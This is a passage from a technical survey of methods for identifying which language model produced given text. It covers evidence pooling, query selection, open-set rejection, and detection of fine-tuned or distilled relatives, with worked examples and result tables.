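A majority vote ignores how confident the detector is. Suppose a detector choosing between models A and B gives A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three responses. B wins the vote by two to one. But the odds for A are 9 to 1 on the first response and 2 to 3 on each of the others, and multiplying them gives 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4. If the two models were equally likely at the start, A has a probability of 0.8. Most of the methods below that combine probabilities add their logarithms, which has the same effect as multiplying the odds.

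Both calculations assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is usually false for responses from one endpoint, because they share a system prompt. If the prompt makes model A write like model B, it does so in every response.

Suppose the detector is right on 80% of responses in four deployments out of five, but an unusual system prompt lowers this to 30% in the fifth. Its average accuracy on single responses is 70%. With 11 responses, the majority is right 99% of the time in the ordinary deployments and 8% of the time in the unusual one, or 81% overall. A hundred more responses would leave the overall figure at about 80%, because they would make the auditor more certain of the wrong answer in the unusual deployment.

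### Forty one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tests pooling with answers that each carry very little information. The model must give one-word answers to questions of the form "Name a smell". Many models output "lavender", but a model that outputs "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, tends to repeat it.

The fingerprint is a table of how often a model gave each answer. To compare an unknown model with candidate m, the method adds up one term for every answer a to a question c:

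log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)]

Here n is the number of times m gave answer a in its reference samples, N is the number of samples, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models, plus one. Suppose A gave "petrichor" in five of its six samples, B gave it in none of its six, and V is 10. The term is log(5.1/7) for A and log(0.1/7) for B, so a single "petrichor" favours A by 51 to 1. The added 0.1 prevents one odd answer from ruling out a candidate.

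With 94 candidates, where guessing would be right 1.1% of the time, the accuracy was:

| Number of questions | Asked once (%) | Asked twice (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.1 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 78.2 | 90.7 |
| 40 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| 96 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

Asking a new question helps identify the model more than repeating an old one, especially when the auditor can make only a few queries. Ten answers identify the model 54.5% of the time if they come from ten different questions, but 41.5% of the time if they come from five. With 40 answers, the gap is under two percentage points.

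Accuracy also depends on how the method combines the answers. On a subset of 66 questions, the formula above identified the model from 40 answers 92% of the time, compared with 76% for counting how many answers matched each candidate's most common ones. Counting matches this way ignores rare answers, which can be the most informative.

Parikh also chose questions with a greedy search, using half of the samples to choose and the other half to test. Ten chosen questions, asked twice, reached 81.1%, against 67.5% for ten random ones. When Parikh swapped the halves, only four of the first ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were chosen again. Many questions seem about equally useful, so the exact choice matters less than avoiding poor ones.

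An experiment with system prompts shows the limit of pooling. Fourteen models answered 31 questions with system prompts, and the method compared their answers with reference samples collected from all 94 models without a system prompt.

| System prompt | Asked twice (%) | Asked four times (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98 | 100 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 89 | 94 |
| A friendly assistant named Ava | 86 | 91 |

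Doubling the number of answers raised accuracy by five points under each system prompt, but accuracy under the Ava prompt was still nine points lower than with no prompt. These system prompts are one sentence long and have nothing to do with smells or reptiles. A long prompt that tells the model how to speak could well reduce accuracy more.

### When to stop asking

An auditor can decide how many queries to send as the answers come in. Das and Gupta describe a procedure that updates the probability of every candidate after each answer. It multiplies each candidate's previous probability by the chance that the candidate would give that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

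Suppose models A and B are equally likely to be the source, and A outputs "petrichor" 80% of the time and B 10% of the time. After one "petrichor", the probability of A is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. After a second, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or 0.98. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of error can stop after the second response.

The auditor can choose the next query by calculating which one should reduce uncertainty the most on average, given the current probabilities. If only two candidates remain plausible, this rule favours a query that separates those two, even if it is useless for the rest. Das and Gupta don't prove that the rule needs the fewest queries.

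They do prove an upper limit on the number that the best procedure needs. The proof first sorts responses into categories, such as refusal or answer. The distance between two models on a query is the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities, which is at most 2. If every pair of the M candidates is at least η apart on some query, the best procedure can keep the risk of error below δ with an average of at most

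(M − 1) × (8/η²) × log((M − 1)/δ)

queries, with the part after the first factor rounded up to a whole number. For 42 models, a distance of 1 and a 5% risk, this comes to 2,214 queries. LLMmap has about the same error rate with eight. The limit is so much higher because the proof runs a knockout tournament, in which each match between two candidates uses its own queries and reduces every response to a yes or no.

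The theory also assumes that each query starts a new conversation and that the auditor knows how often each candidate gives each kind of answer. A hidden system prompt changes those frequencies, so the calculated probability can pass 95% while the real risk of error is well above 5%.

### Letting a model or an algorithm choose

Automatic search for queries goes back to at least *Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024), which uses a language model to write them. This "auditor" model sends its prompts to a set of models, two of which are identical or come from the same family. A "detective" model reads the responses and guesses which two models belong together. The auditor then receives the result of the guess and writes new prompts. Qwen2-72B served as both auditor and detective, but the detective saw only the current responses, so the auditor could not pass it hints.

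The detective found the right pair 72% of the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, since five models form ten possible pairs. Successful prompts were often long tasks with many restrictions, such as a 20-line poem in Shakespeare's style with six metaphors and certain required words.

However, there were only a few experiments per family, and each had at most ten rounds, of which the first three did not count. In five attempts, the detective never matched two copies of Phi-2, a small model that followed the auditor's instructions poorly. The task is also easier than naming an unknown model, because the detective only has to find a matching pair that is guaranteed to be present.

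*Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose queries from a pool of 50 written by Llama 3.3 70B. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here the program builds a set by adding one query at a time, then trains LLMmap's classifier on the answers to the finished set. The reward rises with the classifier's accuracy and falls if the set is too large. Unlike a greedy search, this method can learn to pick a query that improves accuracy only once later queries are added.

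The program selected three queries, which identified the right model in 169 of 180 attempts, or 93.89%. Three random queries from the same pool achieved 82.22%. Selecting the queries clearly helped, but eight of the 21 extra successes came from one model, SmolLM2.

The accuracy is higher than the 90% that LLMmap reached with three queries, but the test was much easier. It covered nine small open models instead of 42, and varied only the temperature and the penalty on repeated words. It used no system prompts, so the result doesn't show whether the three queries have the consistency that Pasquini and colleagues look for. Kurian and colleagues also didn't run a greedy search on their pool. Its 50 queries form only 19,600 sets of three, so a simpler search might have found one just as good.

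### AdaptPrint

All these methods use queries that are fixed in advance or chosen from a fixed pool. This is a problem if the suspect model is a medical or shopping assistant that declines to discuss anything else. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap's eight queries against common filters. One filter flagged three as prompt injections, and another flagged four as attempts to get around safety rules. A third checked whether each query was on topic for each of 18 simulated services, and rejected 133 of the 144 query-service pairs.

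AdaptPrint instead has a language model write questions about the service's own subject, and the same filter rejected only three of 54. The questions need to call for a definite line of reasoning, such as weighing a buyer's needs against a budget, so that a model's answers are similar to each other but differ from those of other models.

It then uses the suspect's response as the starting point for further comparisons. This is meant to give each candidate some of the suspect's context, because a hidden system prompt has already shaped the response. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had four open models respond under a system prompt about Docker, a software tool, and measured how well each model predicted the others' responses and its own. Each model generally predicted its own best.

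For each starting question, AdaptPrint makes three kinds of comparison:

- **Direct:** every candidate answers the question, and AdaptPrint compares the answers with the suspect's.
- **Continuation:** every candidate receives the first part of the suspect's response and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the result with what the suspect actually wrote next. It does this from three cutting points and keeps each candidate's two best scores.
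- **Follow-up:** a language model writes a further question based on the suspect's response. The suspect and the candidates all answer it with the earlier question and response in view.

AdaptPrint scores each pair of texts by averaging the cosine similarity of their embeddings with their Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams the texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" share one of three distinct word 2-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. AdaptPrint then adds up each candidate's scores and picks the candidate with the highest total.

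Li and colleagues tested 12 suspect models under the 18 system prompts, comparing each with 27 candidates. The candidates ran under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, so AdaptPrint had no access to the suspect's hidden prompt. Accuracy averaged 61.6% with one starting question, 75.5% with two and 80.6% with three, so the third question added much less than the second. Combining the kinds of comparison also helped, since none of them exceeded 68% alone with three starting questions.

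LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test, far below its original 95.3%. Many of the system prompts were much longer than those in LLMmap's own experiments, and the candidates were different models. Li and colleagues also compared stored fingerprints, all collected under a single general system prompt, instead of training a classifier on the 27 candidates. With stored fingerprints covering the other 17 system prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. ZeroPrint, which relies on questions about code, reached 78.2%. Much of AdaptPrint's advantage therefore disappears if an auditor can collect reference fingerprints under many configurations.

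AdaptPrint has to query the candidates again for each suspect. With three starting questions, it sends six queries to the suspect and 405 to the 27 candidates, which cost about four cents in total. The result depends on the quality of the questions. The three sets of starting questions scored between 56.0% and 65.7% on their own. Answer length also matters, because extra text lowers the Jaccard similarity. AdaptPrint often failed to recognise Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which gave much longer answers as a candidate than as a suspect.

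### READER

Sometimes an auditor can't choose the queries. A company may have months of logs from an AI service, each recording a different request, and want to know which model wrote the responses. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such records, which also avoids the cost of sending special queries.

READER passes each request and response through another language model, the proxy, whose weights it doesn't change. As the proxy reads, it represents every token of the response by a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. If the response has T tokens with hidden states h_0 to h_(T−1), READER computes two vectors:

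z_0 = (1/T) × the sum of h_t

z_1 = (√2/T) × the sum of h_t × cos[π(t + ½)/T]

The first, z_0, is the average hidden state. The second, z_1, measures how the hidden states change from beginning to end, because its cosine is positive in the first half of the response and negative in the second half. For example, if a response has two tokens whose hidden states are the single numbers 3 and then 1, z_0 is 2 and z_1 is 1. In the reverse order, z_0 is still 2 but z_1 is −1.

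A linear layer with a softmax turns the two vectors into a probability for every candidate. For K responses, the score of candidate c is

S_c = (1/K) × [log p_1(c) + … + log p_K(c)]

where p_k(c) is the probability from response k, and READER names the candidate with the highest score. This form assumes equal numbers of training texts from each candidate. The same trained layer works for one response or a hundred, so an auditor can update the result as new logs arrive.

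For the test, 100 models answered 500 requests of the kind people send to software agents, such as diagnosing a failed build. READER trained on the responses to 400 requests and tried to identify the models from their responses to the other 100. With Qwen3.5-9B as the proxy, its accuracy was:

| Responses | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 50.4 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 96.2 |

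Increasing the number of responses from one to 10 raised accuracy by 36 points, and increasing it to 100 added another 10. With 100 responses, READER made 19 errors in 500 decisions, and in all 19 it confused two models from the same family.

Liu and colleagues adapted other methods to varied requests and combined their results in the same way. LLMmap's accuracy rose from 21.2% with one response to 52.2% with 100. The strongest rival, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, beat READER on single responses, with 55.4%, but reached only 85.0% with 100. A detector's accuracy on single responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a long log. Fine-tuning may have made the Qwen model overconfident, so that its mistakes weighed more heavily in the sum.

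The second vector, z_1, seems unnecessary for this task. With 100 responses, accuracy averaged over four proxies was 95.6% using only z_0 and 95.5% using both vectors. z_1 was much more useful in a separate test of whether two models are related.

READER's errors are independent only if the requests don't share a conversation. The test met this condition by sending every request separately. Real agents often have long conversations where each response builds on the last, so 100 responses from one session would probably identify a model less reliably than 100 separate ones. The test also used the same temperature for every model and did not vary the system prompt.

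When the requests changed to mathematical proofs, the detector trained on software tasks identified only 33.0% of the models, even with 100 responses each. Liu and colleagues also cut the software responses to their first 64 tokens, and the detector scored 50.5%. With 32 tokens, it scored 15.9%. READER also can't reject a model that isn't among its 100 candidates.

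## When the suspect may not be on the list

READER shares this limit with every detector that ends in a softmax, because a softmax has no option for "none of these". Suppose a detector has three candidates, and a text by some fourth model gets scores of 4.1, 1.0 and 0.5. The exponentials of these scores are 60.3, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to 64.7, so the first candidate gets a probability of 60.3/64.7, or 93%.

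That 93% only measures how well one candidate scores relative to the other two. Subtracting 8 from every score gives −3.9, −7.0 and −7.5 but doesn't change the probabilities, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. Even if low scores meant that the text matched all three candidates poorly, the softmax would discard that information.

### Leaving a model out on purpose

Sun and colleagues tested how detectors classify responses from a model they weren't trained on. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their five chat models. For each of the six, they trained a detector on the other five and gave it the missing model's responses. The detectors assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and most of Gemini's. They assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4.

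Sun and colleagues use these results to measure which models are similar, which is reasonable as long as the similarity is treated as relative. ChatGPT was the closest to Grok of the five models available, but a detector trained on both still tells them apart 97.7% of the time.

Collecting more responses makes this mistake more likely. If each of Grok's responses independently has an 82.8% chance of being attributed to ChatGPT, a majority vote over 11 responses will name ChatGPT 99.5% of the time. An auditor who repeated the test would get almost perfectly consistent results that identified the wrong model. In the reseller audit described at the start, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, but they could have been running another small model that the database didn't contain.

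### Enrolling a new model

Papers use "open-set" both for recognising a model enrolled after the method was trained and for rejecting a model that was never enrolled. A method can do the first well and have no way of doing the second. For example, new models are easy to add to a database of averaged embeddings, but there is always a nearest entry, even when the model being tested was never enrolled.

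LLMmap has a version for each task. Both use the variant without a final layer, which turns the answers to its eight queries into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. Pasquini and colleagues train this variant with a contrastive loss, which works on pairs of fingerprints instead of single labelled examples. In a common form of this loss, a pair at distance d adds

d² if the same model gave both sets of answers

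max(0, m − d)² if different models did

where m is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, two fingerprints 0.6 apart add 0.36 if they come from the same model, so training pulls them together. If they come from different models they add 0.16, and training pushes them apart until they are at least 1 apart. Many of the same-model pairs come from different system prompts and sampling settings, which teaches the network to ignore the configuration.

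To enrol a model, the auditor sends it the eight queries, preferably under several configurations, and stores the average of the resulting fingerprints. The network doesn't change. To identify a suspect, LLMmap computes the suspect's fingerprint and returns the model whose stored fingerprint has the highest cosine similarity to it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three situations:

| Model used in training? | Fingerprint in database? | Task | Accuracy (%) |
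| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Name the model | 91.1 |
| No | Yes | Name the model | 81.3 |
| No | In half of the cases | Say whether the model is enrolled | 82.3 |

The first result is about four points below the 95.3% of the version with a fixed list, so being able to add models reduces accuracy. For the second result, Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 41 models, enrolled the one they had left out, and repeated this for all 42. About one identification in five was wrong.

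That test slightly favoured LLMmap, because all 42 models had been used to select the eight queries. On ten newer models that had not been used in the design, accuracy was almost the same, at 81.7%. It averaged 82.0% on the five with no relatives among the original 42, such as IBM's Granite models, and 81.4% on the five with relatives. Training on a model's relatives may help the network, but it can also mistake the model for a relative in the database. In most of its errors, the network named a member of the same family or a derivative.

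### Rejecting a model that nobody enrolled

The obvious way to reject a suspect is to set a distance threshold and answer "none of these" if even the nearest fingerprint is beyond it. This assumes that unlisted models lie further from every stored fingerprint than listed models lie from their own, and that the same threshold works for every model.

Pasquini and colleagues found a single distance threshold unreliable because the typical distance varied from model to model. Suppose model A changes a lot with its system prompt and is usually 0.3 from its stored fingerprint, while model B is usually 0.05 from its own. An unlisted sibling of B is 0.15 from B's fingerprint. A threshold of 0.1 would reject both the sibling and A, while a threshold of 0.35 would accept both.

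They replaced the threshold with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Its inputs are the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, standard deviation and entropy of the distances from the suspect to every fingerprint in the database. (The standard deviation adds no information, since it is the square root of the variance.) To get training examples, they computed these statistics for each known model twice, once with its own fingerprint in the database and once without it. They therefore assume that an unknown model produces the same pattern of distances as a known model whose fingerprint has been removed.

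On the ten newer models, the forest was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can err by accepting an unlisted model, which LLMmap then misnames, or by rejecting a model that is in the database. Pasquini and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. Since the test had equal numbers of listed and unlisted cases, the two error rates must add up to about 35%, but they could be about 18% each, or 5% and 30%.

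The difference matters because real audits won't be evenly split between listed and unlisted models. Suppose both error rates are 17.7% and 50 suspects out of 1,000 are unlisted. The forest correctly flags 41 of those 50 as unlisted, but it also flags 168 of the 950 listed models, so four in five flags are wrong. Pasquini and colleagues expect unlisted suspects only in the short period between a model's release and its enrolment. That seems optimistic, since many companies run private fine-tuned models that no public database will contain.

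### Confidence thresholds

A detector with a softmax can reject a text when the highest probability it assigns is too low. This works for some unlisted models, whose texts fall between the candidates, where no probability is high. But a model can be unlike every candidate and still produce texts that lie far on one candidate's side of the boundary, and the detector then gives that candidate a high probability.

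Suppose a detector uses one feature, h. Candidate A's texts have an h of about 1 and B's about −1, and the detector's scores are 2h for A and −2h for B. Three unlisted models would get these results:

| Unlisted model's h | Probability of A (%) | Distance from A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 98.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | over 99.99 | 4 |

A's own texts get about 98.2%. A confidence threshold can reject the first model but not the third, even though the third is the least like A. A distance threshold can reject both. Neither threshold can reject the second model, which is almost identical to A on this feature.

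*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) tests confidence thresholds in detail on image generators. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise generators from squares of 64 by 64 pixels, and averaged the scores of all the squares in an image. They divided 27 generators at random into 17 known and 10 unknown, and repeated this five times. The network identified the right generator for 95.8% of images from known generators. When they used the highest probability it assigned to any known generator to separate known from unknown generators, the AUC averaged 0.896.

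They then set the threshold so that 95% of images from known generators would pass. The share of images it rejected varied enormously between unknown generators:

| Unknown generator | Images rejected (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Imagen 4 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96 |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49 |
| SDXL | 41 |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18 |
| Grok 2 | 13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 3 |
| Midjourney 6 | 3 |

The network rejected only 8% to 37% of images from fine-tuned versions of SDXL, an open image model, depending on the version. It confidently assigned the others to a known relative. The same may have happened with Midjourney 6, which was unknown in only one of the five draws. In that draw, Midjourney 7 was known.

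DALL·E 3's confident misclassification is harder to explain because the collection contains no other version of DALL·E. In one draw, Livne and colleagues grouped the images from the ten unknown generators by the network's internal features, without labels. DALL·E 3's images formed a clean group, so the features evidently held enough information to separate it from the other nine. The misclassification resembles the third row of the numerical example, though a close resemblance between DALL·E 3 and some known generator could also explain it.

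Enrolling new generators was easier here too. When Livne and colleagues kept the network fixed and retrained only its final layer on all 27 generators, it correctly identified the source of 85.1% of images from the ten new ones, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. The network relies mainly on fine pixel texture, so the exact rates are weak evidence about text, but a text detector's confidence also comes from a softmax.

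### Requiring several classifiers to agree

Another option is to train several classifiers and accept an answer only if they all agree. Bitton and colleagues at Copyleaks, which sells AI-text detection, do this in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025). The approach assumes that the classifiers will disagree about text from an unknown model.

If three classifiers choose independently and at random among four candidates, they all agree one time in 16. They will agree more often if an unknown model strongly resembles one candidate. If each classifier assigns 82.8% of the unknown model's texts to that candidate, as Sun and colleagues' detector did with Grok, all three will agree on the wrong name 57% of the time even if they err independently. Classifiers trained on similar texts probably share many of their errors, which would push the figure closer to 83%.

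Requiring classifiers to agree also discards some correct answers. If three independent classifiers are each right 97% of the time, all three are right together 91% of the time, and the auditor gets no answer in most of the remaining 9% of cases. An auditor can reduce shared errors by using classifiers that examine different features, such as word counts and layout, but a model trained to imitate a candidate could match it on both.

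### A test with a controlled false positive rate

The methods so far start from a list of candidate models. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, instead test whether a text came from one candidate, A, or from any other source. They assume by default that A did not write the text, so a false positive means attributing another source's text to A.

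The test runs the text through A and records the probability that A gives to each token. It then compares two averages over the N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(actual token)

H = −(1/N) × the sum, at every position, of p(y) × log p(y) over all possible tokens y

L measures how improbable the text is under A. H, the average entropy, measures how improbable a next token sampled from A would be on average, across all positions in the text. If A generated the text, L and H should be close, so the test attributes the text to A when they differ by at most a tolerance t.

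Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially as the text gets longer. For small t, the chance of missing a text that A did write is at most

2 × exp[−N × t² / (8.16 × log K)²]

where K is the number of tokens in A's vocabulary. This is a worst-case limit. With 100,000 tokens and a t of 1, it guarantees a miss rate below 5% only for texts of about 33,000 tokens. In their experiments, the AUC for separating A's text from human text came within two points of its 150-token value after at most 75 tokens.

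The limit on false positives assumes that text from the unknown source gives an L that typically differs from H by more than some minimum gap. It also requires t to be less than half that gap. The auditor doesn't need training data from unknown models, but does have to choose a gap for sources nobody has seen.

A different model can violate this assumption. Suppose A always chooses among three words with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Their surprise values are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, so H is 1.04. Model B never uses the third word and chooses the other two equally often. Its text also has an average surprise of 1.04 under A, so the test attributes it to A no matter how long it is, even though counting the words would soon show the difference.

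The test can also fail when A did write the text. At a temperature of zero, A would always choose the first word, which gives an L of 0.69. With a tolerance below 0.35, the test would reject A's own text. The detection experiments use a one-sided version that accepts any text with an L below H + t. That version would avoid the problem but would also accept predictable text from other sources.

In those experiments, "not A" always meant human writing. With the threshold set to attribute at most 1% of human texts to A, the test correctly identified between 72% and 100% of texts from three models. The experiments did not measure how often the test would mistake an unknown language model's text for A's. A separate experiment compared four language models, all of them known. The false positive rate was at most 2%, but the test missed 14% of Llama 3's texts on one dataset and 10% on another, probably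 because Llama 2 was also a candidate.

The auditor needs token probabilities from A, but not from the suspect. If A's provider doesn't supply them, the auditor can estimate them by sampling the next token repeatedly at every position. About 1,000 samples per position were enough in most settings, or 300,000 for a 300-token text. Testing a whole list also raises the chance of a false match. With 42 candidates and a 1% false positive rate for each, an unlisted model would match at least one of them 34% of the time if the errors were independent.

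### When a new configuration counts as unknown

Whether a suspect is "on the list" depends on what counts as the same model. LLMmap treats Llama 3.1 with a new system prompt as the same model. A regulator who has tested a chatbot for safety may want to treat it as a different model once its system prompt changes, because the new prompt can make it behave less safely.

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, built a method for cases where the suspect may not be on the list. They created 237 "instances" from 25 open models by varying the temperature, system prompt and numerical precision of the weights, and including some versions with their safety refusals removed. An unknown suspect in their test is usually a known model in a new configuration.

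FLIPS prompts the suspect for 500 symbols drawn at random from two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at choosing randomly. At most steps, one word was more than twice as probable as the other, so the sequence depended more on the model's biases than on chance. FLIPS turns each sequence into 57 statistics, many of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. Boosted decision trees use these statistics to identify the base model and then the instance, adding up log probabilities over all the sequences.

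With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right instance 77% of the time when all the instances were known. With eight queries it scored 60%, while a version of LLMmap retrained on the same instances never exceeded 33%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since LLMmap had 40 training samples per instance and FLIPS had 300. LLMmap's queries are also designed to get the same answers in every configuration, while this task requires answers that differ between configurations.

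These are corrected results. The first version of the paper reported 96% accuracy with eight queries, but its code had leaked the answers. When a statistic was missing, the code filled it in with that instance's average, which it computed before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the filled-in value identified the instance. Without the leak, the original method scored 24.6%, and Richardeau and colleagues then improved it.

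To test whether FLIPS can reject unknown suspects, Richardeau and colleagues removed 23 randomly chosen instances from the training data. FLIPS uses 38 statistics about the classifier's output, such as the gap between its two highest scores, to decide whether a suspect is unknown. They trained this step by temporarily holding out known instances, and set the threshold to flag half of those as unknown.

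FLIPS's rejection step flagged 41% of the unknown instances, and 23% of all its flags were correct. Among 1,000 suspects, 96 of them unknown, it would flag about 39 unknown instances and 133 known ones. Overall accuracy was 66%. Without the rejection step, it would have been about 69%, because roughly 90% of suspects were known and FLIPS names about 77% of those correctly. The step is useful only to an auditor who considers a missed unknown instance worse than a false alarm.

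FLIPS struggled mostly with unknown instances that closely resembled known ones. For 91% of samples from unknown instances, the known instance it chose differed from the true source in just one respect, such as the system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues removed these similar instances from the known set, the AUC for detecting unknown instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. FLIPS rarely confused different base models, so its low rejection rate doesn't imply that an entirely new model would be equally hard to detect.

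### Why thresholds go out of date

Setting a threshold on known models controls only how often a detector mistakes those models for unknown ones. Livne and colleagues set theirs to accept 95% of images from known generators, but the share of images it caught from unknown generators ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the generator. An auditor can't set the share caught in advance because it depends on models that may not exist yet.

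The auditor can estimate it by treating some current models as unknown, but future models may not resemble them. FLIPS reached 41% instead of its 50% target, even though the simulated and real unknown instances came from the same collection. The gap may be partly due to the classifiers used to set the threshold, which had less training data than the final one. New commercial models are harder because they aren't drawn at random from last year's selection. Many are successors to listed models, and some are trained on listed models' answers, so they may resemble listed models more closely than any model used to set the threshold did.

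As the list grows, a threshold that worked for a small database can become too loose, even if the models don't change. Suppose an unlisted model has a 1% chance of falling within the distance threshold of any one fingerprint. With 42 fingerprints, the chance of at least one false match is 34%, as in the calculation above, and with 200 it is 87%. If a provider updates a listed model and the auditor keeps the old fingerprint, the method may make the opposite error and reject a model it should recognise.

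A more realistic test would set the threshold using models released before a certain date and measure rejection on later ones. It should report the rejection rate for each model, since an average can hide a model that is almost always accepted. It should also report new versions of listed models separately from entirely new families, because a method can reject most new families and still accept nearly all new versions. The auditor has to repeat the test whenever the database changes.

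## Fine-tuned, distilled and other related models

Pasquini and colleagues counted it as an error when LLMmap confused Llama 3 70B with Smaug, its fine-tuned version, because they wanted to identify the exact model. In a lineage test, the same answer would be correct, since Smaug descends from Llama 3.

Identification needs a fingerprint that changes when someone fine-tunes a model, while a lineage test needs one that barely changes under fine-tuning but still differs between models trained separately. One fingerprint can serve both purposes if fine-tuned versions are farther from the original model than its other deployments are, but closer than unrelated models. Suppose two deployments of a model are at most 0.1 apart, its fine-tuned versions are 0.2 to 0.4 away from it, and unrelated models are at least 0.6 away. An auditor can then use a threshold of 0.15 for identification and 0.5 for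 lineage. If one fine-tuned version is 0.8 away and an unrelated model is 0.6 away, no lineage threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

### Telling relatives apart

Models of the same family are much harder for detectors to tell apart than models from different developers. Sun and colleagues got 59.8% accuracy in distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would get 25%. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14B and 32B) to 85.5% (14B and 72B).

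Models with a shared origin can still be easy to tell apart. The same kind of detector distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, but from base Llama only 81.7% of the time. Judged by outputs alone, base Qwen is closer to base Llama than to its own instruction-tuned version. The prompts may have differed between the two tests, but the gap is large, and a lineage test would need the related pair to be harder to distinguish.

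Modarres and colleagues compared many more related pairs. They used a linear classifier on single responses, with their four groups of features combined. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Sizes | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Versions | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Versions | 72.1 |
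| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | Sizes | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Sizes | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Tiers | 82.9 |
| Two versions of Mistral Small | Versions | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | Teacher and student | 77.9 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6 |

At 66.4% accuracy, a prediction from one response is weak evidence, but an auditor who can send many prompts can combine the predictions. A majority vote over 11 responses would be right 87% of the time if the errors were independent.

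The last three pairs come from distillation, in which developers train a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. All three students were easier to tell from their teachers than Llama 3.1 8B was from Llama 3.1 70B. Nvidia made the two Minitron students by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining the remaining weights, whereas Google trained Gemma 2 2B as a new network. The Minitron student of the Mistral model is almost perfectly separable from its teacher despite inheriting its weights, which suggests that outputs don't follow weights closely.

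That result seems to depend on crude features of the text. The 25 counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition alone gave 99.3% accuracy on the Mistral pair, and 98.4% after the researchers removed formatting and punctuation, which leaves little except length and repetition. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the responses, the same counts gave 73.1%. The student may repeat itself more, or write longer or shorter answers.

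To study smaller changes, Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA corrections on 1,200 mathematics problems, then added each correction to the original weights at seven fractions of its full size, from 0.05 to 1. Averaged over all seven fractions and two sets of problems, the word and character counts distinguished the adapted model from the original 60.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.5% for Qwen3 8B. They distinguished models with neighbouring fractions only 51.5% and 56.5% of the time, respectively. A detector can therefore show that a model has changed without identifying which of several small changes someone made. The near-failure on Llama is encouraging for lineage tests because it means a lightly tuned copy still writes much like the original.

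### LeaFBench

LeaFBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, measures how well methods group related models together. It covers seven families of open models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen2.5 (counted as separate families), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama. Its 13 source models are a base model and an instruction-tuned model from each family except TinyLlama, which supplies only a chat model.

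The 149 suspects consist of 65 sets of weights and 84 deployments. The 65 sets of weights are the 13 sources and 52 public derivatives, which other developers made by fine-tuning, LoRA and similar methods, quantization (storing the weights with less precision), merging (combining the weights of several models) or distillation. The 84 deployments run each of the seven instruction-tuned models under 12 configurations. The configurations include role-playing system prompts, instructions to reason step by step, different sampling settings, document retrieval, and two simple attempts at evasion. In one, a small model rewrites each incoming query. In the other, the operator adds random noise to the scores from which the model picks its next word. The benchmark lists 13 kinds of modification, counting the unmodified base model as one.

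Testing every source against every suspect gives 13 × 149 = 1,937 pairs. The two columns for base and instruction-tuned sources average the AUCs that Shao and colleagues report for each source.

| Method | AUC | Base sources | Instruction-tuned sources | TPR at 1% FPR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEF | 0.581 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 28.2 | 87.9 |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 25.3 | 84.4 |
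| Model Equality Testing | 0.654 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 35.6 | 89.2 |
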